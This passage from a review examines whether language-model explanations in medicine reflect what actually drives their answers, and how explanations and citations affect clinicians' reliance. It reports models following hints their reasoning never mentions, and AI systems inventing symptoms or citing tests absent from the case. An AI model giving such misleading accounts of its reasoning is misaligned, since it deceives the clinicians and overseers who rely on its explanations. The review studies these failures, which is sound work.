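| OpenBioLLM 8B | 27% | 28% |
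| GLM-4.7 Flash | 17% | 28% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 8% | 33% |
| MedGemma 27B | 4% | 23% |

Bolla and colleagues give the temperature only for the repeated runs. If they used the same temperature when removing concepts, OpenBioLLM's cited concepts may have had almost no effect, while most of MedGemma's changes were probably caused by the removals. On average, random variation would account for about half of the changes or more. The share of concepts that mattered would then be below 23%, but the finding that wrong answers have more faithful explanations would also be weaker.

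It is also unclear what the researchers removed in some cases. In their worked example, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, one of the "causal" concepts is DiGeorge syndrome, but the printed case doesn't mention it because it is the diagnosis the reader is supposed to infer.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against relying on agreement between models. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%. However, when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%, so the measure may mostly reflect different wording.

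The warning about accuracy and consistency is still sensible, because neither measures what drove an answer. But this study doesn't show that accurate or consistent models give worse explanations.

### Redundant evidence

Removal tests can make good reasons look irrelevant. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack and a blood test that shows heart damage. A doctor would diagnose a heart attack from any two of these. Removing any one of them would not change the diagnosis, so the removal test would classify all three reasons as non-causal.

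This problem affects an example in Afolabi and colleagues' paper, in which a six-month-old boy has an inherited immune disorder and the model quotes "recurrent bacterial infections" as evidence. The researchers blacked out that phrase, but the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. They acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the reasons matter. ERASER's comprehensiveness score avoids part of the problem by removing all the cited evidence together, and the trial-matching study does so by changing every stated reason for rejection.

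Stated reasons are harder to assess when a model can reach the same answer in more than one way. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that explains √144 = 12 by writing that 144 = 12 × 12. If a researcher deletes that step, the model still answers 12, perhaps because it has also memorised the fact. The answer doesn't depend on the step, though the step may still describe one of the model's routes to it.

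The same problem weakens one of the tests by Xu, Gao and colleagues. After they damaged the reasoning, the model could still read the question and work out the answer again. Its accuracy didn't change, which shows that it didn't need the original reasoning, but it might still have used that reasoning the first time.

### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as false. Many parts of a model work at once, so any short explanation has to leave something out. In their experiments, they gave small models general-knowledge questions with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention it.

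They then checked whether those explanations still affected the answer. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting it changed 60%. They also took the reasoning a model wrote after seeing a hint and paired it with the original question, without the hint:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written after the hint) − P(hinted answer | original question, original reasoning)

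For the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models tested. This is good evidence that the hint shaped the reasoning and that the reasoning then shifted the answer, even though the text never named the hint.

This is less reassuring for a doctor. If a hint leads the model to emphasise the evidence for reflux and neglect the evidence for heart disease, the one-sided argument does influence the answer, but the doctor can't see why it is one-sided.

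Zaman and Srivastava also found that models were more likely to mention the hint at least once when they had more attempts. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 explanations that followed the hint. The other two small models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting, extra attempts hardly helped any of the three. A clinician normally reads one explanation, and would miss a mention that appeared only in one of the other 15.

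Barez and colleagues set a higher standard. For them, a faithful explanation has four properties:

- Its steps affect the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on those steps.
- It includes every critical cause.
- The reasoning is sound.

An explanation that leaves out a decisive hint fails this standard even if everything in it is true. The two teams therefore disagree more about what to call faithful than about what models do. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, and Zaman and Srivastava don't argue that every chain of thought is faithful.

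The medical results may look too pessimistic in light of other evidence that Barez and colleagues discuss. On hard problems, a model may need to write out intermediate steps to reach the answer, which makes the written reasoning part of the calculation, but it may simply recall the answer to a familiar exam question. The medical tests of chain of thought described here all used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether written reasoning matters more when a model must work through a long, contradictory patient record.

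### The score depends on the scorer

Researchers also have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared different ways of classifying the same explanations. When the hint was a user's opinion, the classifiers' agreement beyond chance was only 0.06. An automated pipeline classed 883 of these explanations as faithful when a Claude Sonnet judge classed them as unfaithful, and the reverse happened in only two cases. One of the Qwen models ranked first in faithfulness under the pipeline and seventh under the judge.

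According to *Lie to Me* (2026), three scoring methods gave overall faithfulness rates 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Differences this large make it risky to compare rates from different studies. But they can't explain the zero rates for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini in the medical hint test, where manual checks agreed with the software. Claude's 51% is less certain, because a stricter scorer might not count every passing mention of a hint as an admission that it drove the answer.

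### Does a clinician need faithful reasons?

Some researchers argue that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A model might recognise a disease because the case resembles others in its training data, then justify the diagnosis with textbook medicine. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons could help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Doctors also give reasons that don't fully match how they reached a decision, and colleagues can still check those reasons against the patient's chart.

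This argument is largely right for a decision about one patient, because a doctor can check a stated reason without knowing whether it reflects the model's calculation. A reason that refers precisely to the patient's record or a guideline is more useful than a faithful description of the calculation that nobody can check.

However, every statement in an explanation can be true while the fact that matters is missing, and the doctor will find that fact only by also reading the record. Checking an answer against its cited source isn't enough either, because the source may be false. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in a different sense, for answers that stick to the documents a model receives. The researchers replaced the treatments in trial reports with made-up words or toxic substances, and leading models overwhelmingly accepted the false evidence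 and answered confidently.

Faithfulness matters more when people use explanations to supervise a model over many patients. Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 recent medical papers on chain of thought treated it as an account of the model's internal process, for example to diagnose errors. That use fails if the explanation omits the real cause of the answer. A safety team could read thousands of sensible explanations without learning that the model copies the diagnosis in the referral letter.

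If the team already suspects an influence, it can skip the explanations and test the model directly, with a counterfactual audit or by changing the diagnosis in the letter. Faithful explanations would be most valuable for revealing influences that nobody has thought to test, but hint tests can't show whether a model's explanations would include those, because the researchers choose every hint.

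## Do explanations help clinicians decide better?

The most direct test would randomly assign clinicians to see either a model's answer alone or the same answer with an explanation. Both groups would need to see a mix of right and wrong answers. If every answer were right, the most persuasive explanations would seem the best, even if clinicians would have accepted wrong answers just as readily after reading similar explanations.

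In the chest pain case, one group of doctors would read only the incorrect advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The other group would also read the paragraph about tightness that comes with effort and passes with rest. Each doctor would record a decision before and after seeing the advice, so researchers could tell who changed their mind and in which direction. No published study seems to have done all of this with clinicians and explanations written by a language model, though several have done parts of it.

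### Two reliance rates

Appropriate reliance means taking a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it with two rates:

adoption rate = cases in which the clinician switched to the right advice / cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the model was right

resistance rate = cases in which the clinician kept the right answer / cases in which the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong

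Schemmer and colleagues, who developed this framework, call the adoption rate "relative AI reliance" and the resistance rate "relative self-reliance". Ideally, both would be close to 100%. A clinician who always copies the model has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, while one who always ignores it has the reverse.

An explanation can raise one rate and lower the other. Its effect on overall accuracy then depends on how often the model is right:

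change in accuracy = A × change in adoption rate + R × change in resistance rate

Here A is the share of all cases in which the clinician is wrong at first and the model is right, and R is the share in which the clinician is right at first and the model is wrong. The formula assumes that clinicians keep a right answer when the model agrees with it and stay wrong when both are wrong.

Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time on their own, and persuasive explanations raise their adoption rate from 50% to 70% but cut their resistance rate from 80% to 50%. The table shows the result for two models.

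| Model's accuracy | A | R | Gain from adoption | Loss from weaker resistance | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 5% | 4.0 points | 1.5 points | +2.5 points |
| 65% | 10% | 15% | 2.0 points | 4.5 points | −2.5 points |

The explanations persuade doctors equally well in both rows. A hospital that tested the explanations only with the better model would conclude that they help and not notice that doctors had become much worse at catching errors.

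### Three doctors and GPT-3.5

In an early study, *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) compared diagnoses with and without explanations. They took 500 sets of complaints from Russian health records, each with the diagnosis a doctor had entered, and had GPT-3.5 explain the connection between the complaints and the diagnosis. Three experienced doctors judged whether each explained diagnosis was a valid hypothesis, then judged 500 diagnoses without explanations, 473 of which they had already seen.

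Explanations made all three doctors more likely to accept a diagnosis, by about five to nine percentage points. The doctors accepted 38, 39 and 48 diagnoses only when they saw the explanation, and 11, 17 and 7 only when they didn't. If they had changed their minds at random, these two sets of numbers would have been closer.

However, all three doctors saw the explanations first. If they became stricter as they worked through the cases, their agreement would have fallen in the second stage even if the explanations had no effect. But the true effect could be larger than the measured one if they remembered the explanations. In a third stage, more than a month after the first, the doctors saw 131 of the same diagnoses with new explanations and gave the same judgement 93% to 98% of the time, so they probably hadn't become much stricter, although these cases may have been easier.

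A bigger limitation is that nobody knows whether the extra agreement was a good thing. The researchers didn't include diagnoses they knew to be wrong, so the study can't give either reliance rate. They also told GPT-3.5 in the prompt that a diagnostician had made the diagnosis, and asked it to explain why the complaints fitted. A model with those instructions will usually produce a case for the diagnosis, whether or not it is correct.

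In the 388 cases where all three doctors accepted the diagnosis, at least two of them found an error in 5% of GPT-3.5's explanations, and at least one did in 30%. A medically trained member of the team reviewed 40 of the faulty explanations and found that the most common fault was invented symptoms. An invented symptom gives a doctor a false reason to agree, and the doctor can discover this only by checking the record.

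Explanations don't always change a clinician's mind. In Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues' *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist assessed patients' risk of type 2 diabetes from two clinical notes, then read a model's explanations of its own assessments. The endocrinologist didn't change any judgements. Chaturvedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations weren't unduly persuasive, but it could equally mean that they weren't useful. The study is weak evidence for either interpretation because it involved only one expert and a few cases.

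### When the advice is wrong on purpose

Researchers can measure clinicians' resistance to wrong predictions much more efficiently by planting errors. In a 2023 trial led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, reports that the clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model than when they worked unaided. Highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to reverse the fall.

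This study is the clearest test of how explanations affect clinicians, because it included wrong predictions both with and without explanations. But the explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the lung the model relied on, without showing what it inferred from them. A written reason such as "heart failure is likely because the patient is elderly" might expose the bias more clearly, but it might also make the wrong diagnosis more convincing, so we can't assume the result applies to language models.

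Ihsan Qazi and colleagues used written advice in a trial in Lahore, Pakistan. As Bihorac describes it, 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases. Half had access to accurate suggestions on every case, and the other half to suggestions with errors in three of the cases. The first group averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score and the second 73.3%. If the groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 23 points on the cases that contained them.

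In one of those cases, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test result that was not in the case. A physician could have caught the error by noticing that the case included no such test. But the trial had no group that saw the wrong diagnosis without the false evidence, so it can't show how much the reasons contributed to the harm. It also had no untrained group, so the effect of the course is unknown.

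### Citations and CORA

Many clinical tools now show sources next to their answers so that clinicians can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use such sources. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports, checks whether it has found enough, and searches again if not. A language model then answers the question and lists the passages it used. In the physician study, this model was Llama 4 Scout, which hospitals can run on their own computers.

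Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a physician:

- chose an answer without help
- saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted
- marked each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer
- kept or changed the original answer

CORA gave no reasoning of its own, so the study tests whether displayed evidence helps physicians, not whether a written explanation does.

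The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 17 of those 23 cases, they followed wrong advice from CORA. The published counts imply that in the other six, CORA agreed with the physician's right answer but the physician changed it.

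The next table gives the adoption and resistance rates for all decisions, then separately by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the passages | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

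When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues call this "grounding miscalibration", meaning that the evidence looks stronger than it is. They suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to prove an answer it doesn't establish, which would make it more dangerous than no citation.

The physicians' judgements of the passages were somewhat informative about whether CORA was right. Across the 219 disagreements in the table, when the physician saw support, CORA was right 84% of the time and physicians sided with it about 75% of the time. When the physician saw none, CORA was still right 67% of the time, but physicians sided with it only about 25% of the time. They reacted to the citations much more strongly than the difference in CORA's accuracy justified.

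Physicians also made more errors by rejecting right advice (61 cases) than by following wrong advice (17 cases). CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions and physicians in 82.6%, so they would have been more accurate if they had always copied it. Warning physicians to be more sceptical could therefore lower their accuracy. This doesn't justify always copying CORA, because some mistakes are much more harmful than others and CORA may do worse on ordinary patients.

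### What the CORA study can't separate

The study did not randomize whether a citation seemed supportive. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing would probably read the passages more generously. The instructions above every rating told them to judge support separately from whether the answer was right, but people may not be able to do this reliably. Some questions may also have been so confusing that physicians both rated the passages generously and changed their minds. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the causal claim made by "lead to" in the study's title.

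The study also had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations, so the rise in accuracy might have come entirely from the answer. Some of it might also have come from having a second chance to think. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, but this assumes the answer key and every guideline and textbook passage were correct and up to date.

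Other features of the study could have made physicians more or less careful than they are at work. They had to rate every passage before they could continue, whereas a busy doctor might not open any of them. But they didn't see the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and seeing them might have increased their trust. The researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question. They also used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

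The small number of wrong answers is a problem for any study of this kind. Only 48 of the 736 decisions involved a physician who was right at first and a model that was wrong. The difference between resistance rates of 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is too large to attribute to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the first rate and 79% to 100% for the second.

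To have an 80% chance of detecting that explanations cut resistance from 80% to 65%, researchers would need about 140 such decisions in each group. At CORA's rate, that would take more than 4,000 decisions in total, or about 265 physicians answering 16 questions each. If the researchers made half of the model's answers wrong, about 50 physicians would be enough. Both physician counts are minimums, because one physician's decisions tend to resemble each other. Planting so many errors could also make physicians unusually suspicious, so they might resist more often than they would in a clinic.

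### Trials of access to a model

The best-known randomized trials compare clinicians who can use a model with clinicians who can't. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise three of them in *AI Consilium*. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In the same group's 2025 trial, 92 physicians worked on decisions about patient care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

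The third trial tested the order in which clinicians and the AI gave their opinions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to use the AI for either a first or a second opinion. According to Bokov and colleagues, both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

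These trials measure the effect of access to a model, which is the first thing a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy one. They can't isolate the effect of explanations, because clinicians with access got the model's suggestions and reasons together. In the 2024 trial, for example, physicians may have gained little because they ignored good suggestions, found the reasons unconvincing, or asked the wrong questions, and the trial's design doesn't let us tell which.

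The table sets out what each study of clinicians compared.

| Study | Clinicians | Comparison | Does it isolate the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Physicians | GPT-4 or conventional resources | No |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 92 physicians | GPT-4 or conventional resources | No |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 clinicians | AI as first opinion, AI as second opinion, or conventional resources | No |
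| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Accurate advice or advice with some errors | No |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Before and after seeing an answer with citations | No |
| Umerenkov and colleagues | 3 doctors | Diagnoses with and without explanations | Partly, because the order was fixed |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Biased predictions with and without explanations | Yes, but for images |

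A smaller study suggests that physicians rely on AI more when a case is outside their usual work. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for patients, read an AI's recommendations and revised their plans. On specialist cases, their adherence to evidence-based recommendations doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. They left 7.5% of their plans unchanged on these cases, compared with 22.1% on familiar primary care cases.

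This could be sensible, because physicians have more to learn about cases they rarely see. But they would also find it hardest to spot a bad recommendation in those cases. The study can't show which effect was larger, because it had no comparison group and measured adherence to recommendations without separating right advice from wrong. The physicians did filter what they read. They had to consider time and money, which didn't limit the tests and referrals the AI could list.

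Clinicians don't seem to discount advice just because it comes from an AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October news report, describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. Labeling advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to make doctors check it more closely. However, the trial varied the perceived source of the advice, not the explanation, and adopting AI and human advice at the same rate is appropriate only if both are equally good.

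### Opposite results from laypeople

Two studies from 2026 randomly assigned people to see an AI's predictions with or without written explanations. Both included right and wrong predictions, but they tested laypeople on tasks outside medicine. They reached opposite results.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Eighty people in four groups each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which predicted six answers correctly and four incorrectly.

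| What people saw with the prediction | Accuracy | Agreed with right predictions | Found the right answer when the prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did better when its predictions were right and when they were wrong. They also beat ChatGPT-5's own accuracy of 60%, which clinicians in the medical studies have generally failed to do. The last two columns aren't adoption and resistance rates, because nobody recorded an answer before seeing the prediction. With only 20 people in each group, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The improvement on wrong predictions is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because the paper prints identical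 test statistics for the two results, and one of them is probably a copying error.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, so the explanations made them more confident but not more accurate. A second experiment with 100 people also found no significant difference between predictions alone and predictions with explanations.

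The larger study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), had 320 participants. They read a short profile and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They all saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

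None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, and a substantial part of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing.

The results may conflict because people can check some explanations but not others. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an explanation and may notice where it fails. A student's profile doesn't determine whether the student will pass, so an explanation can make either prediction sound reasonable, and the reader has nothing to check it against. Neither study tested this directly, and the studies also differed in the model, the number of people and how often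 the AI was right.

If this is the reason, explanations should help with some medical decisions more than others. A doctor who has the chest pain message can check whether the model's paragraph covers every episode and compare the advice with a guideline. A prediction that a patient has a 20% chance of dying within a year is more like the student's profile, because the doctor can confirm the facts in the explanation but not that they imply a 20% risk. The benefit could also depend on the doctor, since a dermatologist may be able to check an argument about a rash that a family doctor would have to take on trust.

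### The FDA's condition of independent review

US law relies on clinicians being able to check a model's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
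- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient.

This exemption could not cover a chatbot that advised the man with chest pain directly, because he is not a health professional, but it might cover a tool that gave the same advice to his doctor. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption and became more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The condition of independent review still applies, because it is part of the statute.

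The condition concerns what the software makes possible and what its developer intends. It doesn't require evidence that clinicians review the basis for the software's advice, or that they make better decisions when they do. Research therefore has to test the assumptions that clinicians will check the basis if they can see it and that checking will protect them from wrong advice.

The CORA study required physicians to examine every cited passage, so it is the most relevant evidence on the second assumption but can't test the first. Reviewing the passages seems to protect physicians when the gap in the evidence is obvious, but much less when the evidence looks relevant. Chanda and colleagues warn that citations meant to encourage checking can end up replacing it.

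The "basis" of a language model's recommendation is also ambiguous. It could mean the medical grounds, which a guideline passage or a written argument can provide, or whatever caused the model to give that answer. A written explanation may not reveal that cause, since models often follow hints that their explanations never mention.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that displaying the basis for an answer is a sufficient safeguard. It also doesn't show that hiding the basis would be better, and the results on the logic questions suggest that a good explanation can help people catch errors. Chanda and colleagues propose several designs that might improve review. Software could warn when its search found only weak evidence, show whether a passage proves the answer or only covers the same subject, or require a specific check before a physician changes an answer. They also propose an experiment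 to separate the effect of the answer from that of the evidence. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and would include some answers without citations.
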